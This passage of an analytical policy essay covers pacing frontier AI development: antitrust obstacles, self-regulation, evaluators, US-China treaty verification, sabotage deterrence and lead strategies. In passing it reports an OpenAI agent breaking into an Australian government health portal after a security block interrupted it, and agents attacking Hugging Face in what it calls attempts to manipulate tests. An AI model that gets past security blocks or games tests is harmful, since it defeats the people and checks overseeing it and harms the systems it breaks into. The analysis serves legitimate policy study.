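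Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Some senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The administration's term "moat-digging" suggests that the companies wanted protection from competitors. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time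 (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

Lawyers disagree about how much of an obstacle antitrust law is. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the argument about a waiver suggests. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to keep the law from deterring legitimate cooperation on security. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, though they too suggest a way to structure safety talks.

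For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts how the law should treat competitors who agree that safety requires a slower rollout. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems a reasonable place to start. Customers lose little when companies warn one another about a flaw in their safeguards, but they do lose something when companies agree to release better models later. A regulator could say in advance which terms it would accept, though this would not stop private customers from suing.

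Companies could also use the threat of a lawsuit as an excuse not to slow down. Successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If ten million subscribers paid $240 a year and a slowdown cost each of them a tenth of that, the companies would owe $720 million, which is only about 0.05% of the $1.4 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment. A company that expected a catastrophe would presumably take that risk, although its executives might worry more about criminal charges, which the law allows in serious cases.

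### Who gains from a slower race

Karpf (2026) takes the administration's suspicion further in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He points out that Anthropic is winning the AI race and argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to commercial ambition, since Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Amodei gives critics some support in his own essay, where he promises that pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage.

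Whether a slowdown helps the leader depends on its design. If a rival is three months behind and everyone slows to half speed, the rival needs six months to reach where the leader is today, so a limit on the rate of progress doubles the lead in time. A limit on capability shrinks the lead, because the leader reaches the limit first and has to wait while the others catch up. Amodei's September essay proposed limits on the rate, and OpenAI later proposed limits on capability. If Karpf is right about who is ahead, each proposal suits the company it came from, but that is not evidence that either is insincere.

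A larger lead might even make the race safer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can take more precautions the further ahead it is. But the companies behind also have to agree to a speed limit. In 1946 the Soviet Union refused a plan that would have preserved America's nuclear advantage, and a developer in second place has a similar reason to refuse a limit. A deal is more likely if it offers the companies behind something, such as time to catch up at each limit.

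### Does good practice spread by competition?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also make companies more careful, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". For example, when somebody joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

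The mechanism is plausible, and developers do copy one another's safety policies. But it should work much better for practices that barely slow a company down than for those that cause long delays. Suppose a practice slows a company's research by 1% and attracts people who speed it up by 2%. The company gains by adopting it whatever its rivals do. A six-week delay would have to attract people who saved the company more than six weeks, and a better reputation probably wouldn't attract enough of them. Anthropic's history fits this pattern. In February 2026, it gave up its pledge to pause. Its rivals had not made the same commitment, and keeping it might have put Anthropic at a serious disadvantage.

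Outside evaluators support Amodei's argument better. Anthropic committed to using them on 12 September and had begun working with them by November. Six companies endorsed outside assessment only 17 days after the commitment, although the accord calls for an auditor rather than evaluators with the same access as employees. Competition may have had little to do with their endorsement, since they signed in front of the president after a summer of break-ins, and several had embarrassing incidents to explain. There would be better evidence for the Race to the Top if, without political pressure, a rival adopted a costly precaution because it was losing recruits or customers.

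The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) raises two further objections in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He worries that job candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much it matters. His larger objection is that Anthropic also pulls its rivals into a race to superintelligence, while the safety standard it sets is "still woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The strategy reduces the danger only if the extra caution outweighs the extra speed, and nobody has measured either. Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes makes such sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not.

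### Who makes the companies keep their word

Karpf mainly objects that companies should not police themselves. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, and Karpf argues that an evaluator earning a fifth of that, working beside its staff on the same data, would eventually apply for a job there. METR is the obvious candidate for the work, but a critic Karpf quotes says that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it.

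METR's report on the Hugging Face attack was unflattering to OpenAI, which suggests that outsiders are not bound to be outmatched. But its investigators could examine only what OpenAI let them see. Evaluators inside a company may therefore be good at finding problems but unable to make anyone act on them. In the example at the start of this section, discovery deterred cheating because the rival would respond, but a company that risks only embarrassment from a report may prefer that to losing the race.

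Amodei's second essay answers part of this complaint by asking for a law that would require companies to assess risks, test and audit their models, and give evaluators access. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control the pace of frontier development as a whole. Mowshowitz quotes with approval passages in which Amodei says that states should remain free to go further in most areas and that companies that comply should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Karpf had objected that Amodei favours only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage. That objection would fit rules that require what Anthropic already does, but it fits speed limits and continued liability less well, because they could burden Anthropic as much as any other company.

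The government has so far not taken part. Trump rejected the calls for regulation in September, claiming that strong rules would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The accord mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Amodei also worries that lawmaking is too slow. In his June essay on policy, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. A law that took two years to pass could come too late for the models it was meant to regulate.

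A law would also need serious penalties. A fine of $100 million would be less than 0.01% of OpenAI's reported valuation, so a company that expected to win the race by breaking the rules would pay it. The power to stop a training run would be a much stronger deterrent. Even then, an American law would bind only developers within its reach, and American companies could still cite Chinese developers as a reason not to slow down.

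## Agreement, threat or lead as ways out between states

A speed limit set by America or China would not bind developers in the other country. A government that wants both countries to slow down can negotiate a shared limit, or it can threaten to sabotage a rival that gets too close to superintelligence. It can also try to get far enough ahead to slow down alone without being overtaken.

### What a treaty would limit

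In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studies the dangers of superintelligence, published a detailed draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would stop developing more dangerous AI but keep using the applications they already have.

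The draft would bar members from training any model with more than 10²⁴ calculations (a one followed by 24 zeros). They would also have to declare any training run above 10²² and let inspectors monitor it. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. New models could therefore use at most a twentieth as many, although better methods can achieve more with each calculation.

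For that reason the draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect. This ban would be very hard to enforce, because a new algorithm, unlike a data centre, may fit on a few pages. Inspectors would have to interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues thought their treaty would have been enough to prevent superintelligence if governments had adopted it at once, but warned that new methods could weaken it. They also admitted that governments did not yet have the will to adopt it.

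### Counting chips and checking their use

Under the draft treaty, any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored data centre. An H100 can do roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. At that rate, 16 of them would need about four years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ calculations, so inspectors could safely ignore anyone with a handful of chips.

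To find the larger groups, inspectors would start with the factories, since few companies can make advanced chips. They could compare production and sales records with the chips they find, but even small errors would matter. Suppose the world has ten million H100s and the records fail to account for 1% of them. Those 100,000 chips could reach the treaty's limit in under six hours and exceed it a hundredfold in just over three weeks.

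A data centre with 100,000 chips would be hard to hide because it would use about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes. A cheat could instead spread the chips across a hundred sites, each using little more power than a factory. Training one model across so many sites is slower and more difficult, but better methods would make it easier, so the draft bans research that helps cheats avoid detection.

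Inspectors would also have to check what the declared chips are doing, since the same chips can run an old model for hospitals or train a new one. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model it was working on. Inspectors would later pick chips at random, and the owner would have to produce training records that matched the fingerprints. The inspectors would not need to copy the models. If 1% of a country's chips had done forbidden work, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those chips.

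That would ease the problem Coe and Vaynman found in older arms control, where inspections strict enough to catch cheating also helped an attacker. Part of the problem would remain, because a list of every large data centre is also a list of targets. Each side would also have to trust the hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer concerns about hidden access to its H20 chips. Nvidia denied there was any, but a government that suspects ordinary American chips is unlikely to accept an American monitoring device without taking it apart. American inspectors would have the same doubts about Huawei's chips.

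Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that states could eventually use six largely independent methods to check compliance with an AI agreement, including features built into the chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. A state that cheated would have to evade several methods at once. If three methods each had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one caught it. But much of the equipment still needs development, so a treaty signed now would have to start with cruder checks.

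### Agreeing when to brake

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026) suggests a less ambitious agreement. Wagman used to chair a group at the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that fights money laundering. She argues that Washington and Beijing disagree about too much to negotiate a permanent limit on the speed of AI development, but that neither would benefit from losing control of AI. They could therefore agree on warning signs, and on which development steps to slow or pause when those signs appear and safeguards are not keeping up.

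Wagman's signs include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, and an unusual rise in the use of chips. A rival could probably see only the last of these from outside. The others would show up first in a company's internal records, so American and Chinese companies would need to let someone trusted by the other country's government examine those records.

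Vague signs would also cause the same problem that Barrett and Dannenberg saw in their experiments, where students kept their pledges when they knew the danger line and broke them when it was uncertain. "More sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests" could describe the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but OpenAI might have replied that its agents were unusual and that it had fixed the fault. If the two governments agreed on numbers in advance, such as the share of research tasks that AI completes without human help, they would have less to argue about.

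The agreement would also have to specify who slows down. If each country slows down only when it reaches a sign itself, the leader loses its lead, as it would under a limit on capability. If both slow down as soon as either reaches a sign, the follower has to slow down because of something its rival did.

Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly". The more a state would gain from leading alone, the more detectable cheating needs to be. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma between two companies, a 26% chance of catching cheating in time was enough to deter it. If leading alone is worth 20 instead of 10, as it might be for a state that hopes to dominate the world, the chance has to be about 67%.

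The risk of being caught deters a state only if it expects consequences. A government that broke out of the treaty openly would have to expel the inspectors from its data centres, which would alert other countries. They would then have perhaps some months to respond before it finished a dangerous model. A secret breakout could leave them no time. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has members begin with measures such as sanctions, but permits sabotage and even military strikes on data centres as a last resort, so a treaty of this kind depends partly on threats.

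### Trade pressure and the November chip rule

A treaty would also fail if China refused to join. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It concludes that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a deal that restrains both countries.

Pressure of this sort works only if China can end it by cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, a country gets 7 if it races while the other holds back, and 5 if both hold back. Suppose trade restrictions reduce its payoff by 3. If the restrictions apply only while it races, it gets 4 for racing and 5 for holding back, so it holds back. If they apply whatever it does, it gets 4 for racing and only 2 for holding back, so it has as much reason to race as it would without restrictions.

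The restrictions now in force look more like the second kind. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced further limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Until then, a Chinese developer could use Nvidia's best chips without importing them.

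The rule may well hurt Chinese developers. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses such access entirely. This suggests Washington has something valuable to offer in exchange for restraint. But Washington has not said it would lift the rule if China slowed down and let inspectors verify it.

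The offer may also lose value over time. According to AsiaOne, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy with a licence, because they are trying to build up their own chip industry. Bessent thinks that industry is probably many years behind. That would give the United States time before it has to bargain, but if he is wrong, American chips will be worth much less to China by the time Washington offers them.

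China can also apply pressure. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic products, and it suspended them after Trump and Xi reached a trade truce. An American threat to throttle China's AI could therefore start another trade fight that ends in a truce without an agreement about AI. For Goldstein and Salib's plan to work, the allies that supply chips and chipmaking machines would have to take part, and the American government would have to be willing to accept retaliation.

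### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

CCTV's *A "turning point" for Chinese and American AI?* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster, traces talks on AI between the American and Chinese governments to a 2023 summit. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the technology's risks, and that November the two countries' presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

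The first conversation took place that September as part of a round of trade negotiations in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry in Yicai's *China and the US hold first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations* (2026). Xi came to Washington days later. Xinhua's *Xi Jinping holds talks with US President Trump* (2026) reports that he told Trump their countries should each use their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and that humans must keep control of AI.

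Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Yonhap, 2026, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But their summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

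An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. According to CCTV, one of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government health portal in June 2026 after a security block interrupted its collection of medical data. OpenAI apologised publicly on 28 September. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might have mistaken the break-in for an attack by the American government. Washington could have quickly sent a message explaining it, if OpenAI had told Washington and Beijing believed the explanation.

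How the channel would work is still uncertain. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood it was already running. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out in mid-November that neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Like the hotline of 1963, the channel costs little and restricts neither side.

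The November round of the dialogue was supposed to go further. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. A month earlier China's Foreign Ministry had declined to give a date and referred the question to another department (Wallstreetcn's *When will the first meeting of the China-US AI dialogue take place?*).

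It is unclear whether the round took place. On 24 November, after the summit, Caixin's *China-US AI dialogue* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month. In it, Gilad Abiri calls the incident channel a good first step but points out that it helps only after something has gone wrong. Abiri wants the two governments to next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

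Accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November differ too. In *Trump says he and Xi agreed on joint AI safety measures* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, Trump says the two leaders agreed to draw up safety rules together. Bessent described something narrower, that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese government's published account, *Xi Jinping meets US President Trump* (Yang and Wang, 2026), mentions neither. In it, Xi calls for more coordination against AI risks, and Trump lists superintelligence alongside farm products and energy as areas for cooperation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the two leaders' approaches as contrasting, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

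A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions could still do some good. According to a CNN report relayed by CCTV, an American military system for analysing intelligence wrongly identified a merchant ship as carrying nuclear material. Forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer looked more closely and found that an AI chatbot had helped produce the intelligence report. But neither country could easily check that the other was keeping such a promise, and it would not slow AI development. The presidents may return to the subject in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

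### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI. They think a state that saw a rival about to gain complete dominance through AI would sabotage the rival's project rather than accept defeat. If every major power expects this, none has much to gain from racing for dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in return.

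The strategy lists possible attacks in order of severity. A state could begin by spying on the project, then secretly damage its training runs with cyberattacks. If that failed, it could openly attack the power stations or computers the project needs, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the major powers can already do these things, so the threat exists whether or not anyone announces it. They want states to make the threat more predictable by agreeing on the order of the steps, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections.

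To carry out such a threat, a state must first detect a bid for superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a 2025 AI Frontiers article, that this is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. The number of chips is a poor guide because a better algorithm can produce a large advance without a new building. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many Americans with a model that came close to the best American ones, despite having fewer advanced chips.

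False alarms could be as dangerous as missed bids for superintelligence. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is making such a bid, and that intelligence agencies would detect 90% of real bids but raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Only about 32% of alarms would then be real, so if every alarm led to an attack, about two out of three attacks would hit a country that was not making a bid.

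There may be no clear moment to raise the alarm. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and each generation speeds up the next. By September 2026, according to Amodei, AI systems were already helping to build their successors. If their share of the work rises from 60% to 70% and then to 80%, a rival has to decide which increase justifies an attack.

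The state must also be able to stop the project. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised doubts about whether it could in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A developer can spread its work over many data centres or put them underground. Copies of a model survive the loss of any one building, and the developer's researchers remember what they have learned.

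Stuxnet, the best-known case of sabotage by software, supports these doubts. The program, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have written, attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in 2009 and 2010. David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them and continued enriching. Sabotage can still delay a project. If an attack every six months set a project back by three months, the project would advance at half speed. But the victim also learns from each attack which weaknesses to repair.

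Advanced AI may weaken the threat further, because the state that most needs to make it is the one that is behind. That state would have to break into the computers of a rival whose models are better at finding and repairing flaws. If it expects this gap to grow, it has a reason to attack early. It could also use missiles, which good software does not defend against.

Sabotage risks starting a war. Suppose losing the race would do a state 20 units of harm, a war would do it 50, and sabotage has a 60% chance of stopping a real bid. If the state is certain that the bid is real, an attack makes sense if the chance of starting a war is below 24%. If it is only 32% sure, as in the example above, that chance must be below about 8%. A state that calculates carefully would then seldom attack, and a rival that understands this has little reason to fear an attack. To make its threat believable, the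 state may have to seem more willing to go to war than is sensible, like a driver in a game of chicken.

Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that nuclear deterrence also works without certainty. A government does not need to be sure of an attack to be deterred, because even a modest chance of losing a $50 billion data centre might discourage its investors. Their strategy may also help diplomacy, since a country that fears sabotage has a reason to let inspectors verify that it is not making a bid for AI dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, also allow for "carefully crafted deterrence measures" alongside cooperation. The threat is more plausible as a way to enforce an agreed limit than as a replacement for one, because an agreement can specify what would provoke an attack and provide inspections to check whether it has happened.

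### Winning first and slowing down later

A government that distrusts treaties and fears a war over data centres may prefer to rely on staying ahead of its rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States will have no time for caution if it is only a couple of months ahead when superintelligence comes within reach, but that with a lead of a year or two it could use part of that time for safety. Amodei argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* the same year that democracies should build an advantage, partly by limiting their adversaries' access to chips. They could then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for no longer competing.

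This strategy is attractive because it seems to require nothing from the rival. It also has theoretical support, since the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model takes more precautions the further ahead it is. Bessent gives a more immediate reason, saying that American developers must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are already using.

The plan works only if the lead is longer than the safety work takes. VandeHei estimated the lead at about half a year, and nobody knows whether that is enough. The leader also has to know how far ahead it is. Suppose American officials think their lead is equally likely to be anything from two months to ten. If they will accept at most a 10% chance of China overtaking them, they can pause for only 2.8 months, less than half the average lead of six months.

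The leading state must then choose to stop. Bessent speaks of maintaining the lead, which is a different aim from using it to stop. A government that has justified years of effort by the danger of falling behind may also find it hard to announce that it can now stop safely. In the 1940s the United States had the atomic bomb for four years before the Soviet Union did. During that time it proposed the Baruch Plan but kept building bombs.

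In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing would make catastrophe considerably more likely, in part because it would leave too little time for safety research to be effective and could destabilise relations between nuclear powers. They also doubt that the winner could dominate the losers. If they are right on both points, the United States would be running these risks for a moderate advantage, which might be worth having but would hardly justify a large risk of extinction.

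In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman assume instead that the winner could dominate the losers, so they expect a race to risk war. They also warn that whoever controlled a superintelligence, whether a president or a company, might no longer need the consent of voters or courts, so a race to protect liberal democracy could undermine it.

These two arguments show a difficulty with the strategy, because the greater the advantage a lead would bring, the more reason the rival has to prevent it. In the table's simple example, the country that is behind values winning at 10, losing at −20 and war at −50. The example assumes that successful sabotage would make the race even again.

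| Chance that the country behind still wins | Its average payoff if it does nothing | It gains by attacking if the chance of war is below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | Never gains |
| 25% | −12.5 | 17% |
| 5% | −18.5 | 30% |

A lead long enough to allow a careful pause is therefore also the most likely to provoke an attack. The numbers are invented, and a government may be too cautious to gamble on war even when a calculation favours it. But the rival can also defeat the strategy without attacking. It can steal the leader's models or train its own on their output. It can also cut its safety work to catch up, as the laggard does in Roussel and colleagues' model when the leader pauses.

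In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall and colleagues suspect that China is not trying to reach superintelligence first. If they are right, the United States would lose little by slowing down, which is another reason to doubt that it needs to race. A supporter of the lead strategy could fairly answer that their evidence is too weak to stake the country's security on. But that is a better argument for watching China closely and protecting the existing lead than for going as fast as possible. Better security against theft, for example, protects a lead without making anyone's models more dangerous.

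### When the other side does not believe you

Each of the three strategies relies on the rival believing something, even the third, which appears to rely only on speed.

| Strategy | What the rival has to believe | What it may do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | You will keep the limit if it does | Refuse to sign, or sign and prepare to cheat |
| Threat | You can see a bid for superintelligence and will attack it | Continue, so that you must attack or back down |
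| Lead | You will slow down once you are ahead and will not use your power against it | Race harder, steal your models or attack |

Disbelief does less immediate damage to an agreement than to a threat or a lead. If China thinks that the United States would cheat, it does not sign, and the race continues much as before. The two governments can address this disbelief with better inspections and try again, because a Chinese inspector who counts the chips in an American data centre does not need to trust the American president.

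The greater danger for an agreement is that one country wrongly trusts the other to comply. If it keeps its word while the other secretly races, it could lose everything, and it might not find out until too late. Supporters of a lead are right to worry about this, and it is a reason to start with limits where a country could survive if the other side cheated, as the United States survived Soviet cheating on biological weapons.

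A threat becomes dangerous as soon as the other state disbelieves it, because the government that made it must then either attack, and perhaps start a war, or show that its threats are empty. It can reduce this risk by starting with small, reversible acts, such as corrupting a single training run. But the victim may mistake such an attack for an ordinary fault and remain unconvinced, or recognise it and retaliate.

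A leader has the most trouble making its promise believable, because other states cannot inspect its intentions. The United States could open its data centres to show that it is keeping a limit today, but it cannot prove what it would do with superintelligence in five years, under another president. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend that the leader promise to let its rival keep its own form of government. That promise would be more believable if the leader gave up some of its ability to break it, for instance by letting the rival hold part of the computing power both countries relied on.

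The strategies can also undermine one another. The chip rule took effect on 19 November, the day Xi asked Trump for more coordination on AI safety. The next day Bessent praised their agreement on military AI and called for America to keep its lead. He sees no contradiction, since the two countries can compete and still keep humans involved in military decisions. But Chinese officials who suspect that calls for a slowdown are meant to preserve an American advantage could reasonably take the chip rule as confirmation. Washington could easily test that suspicion by announcing which inspections and limits would lead it to relax the rule.
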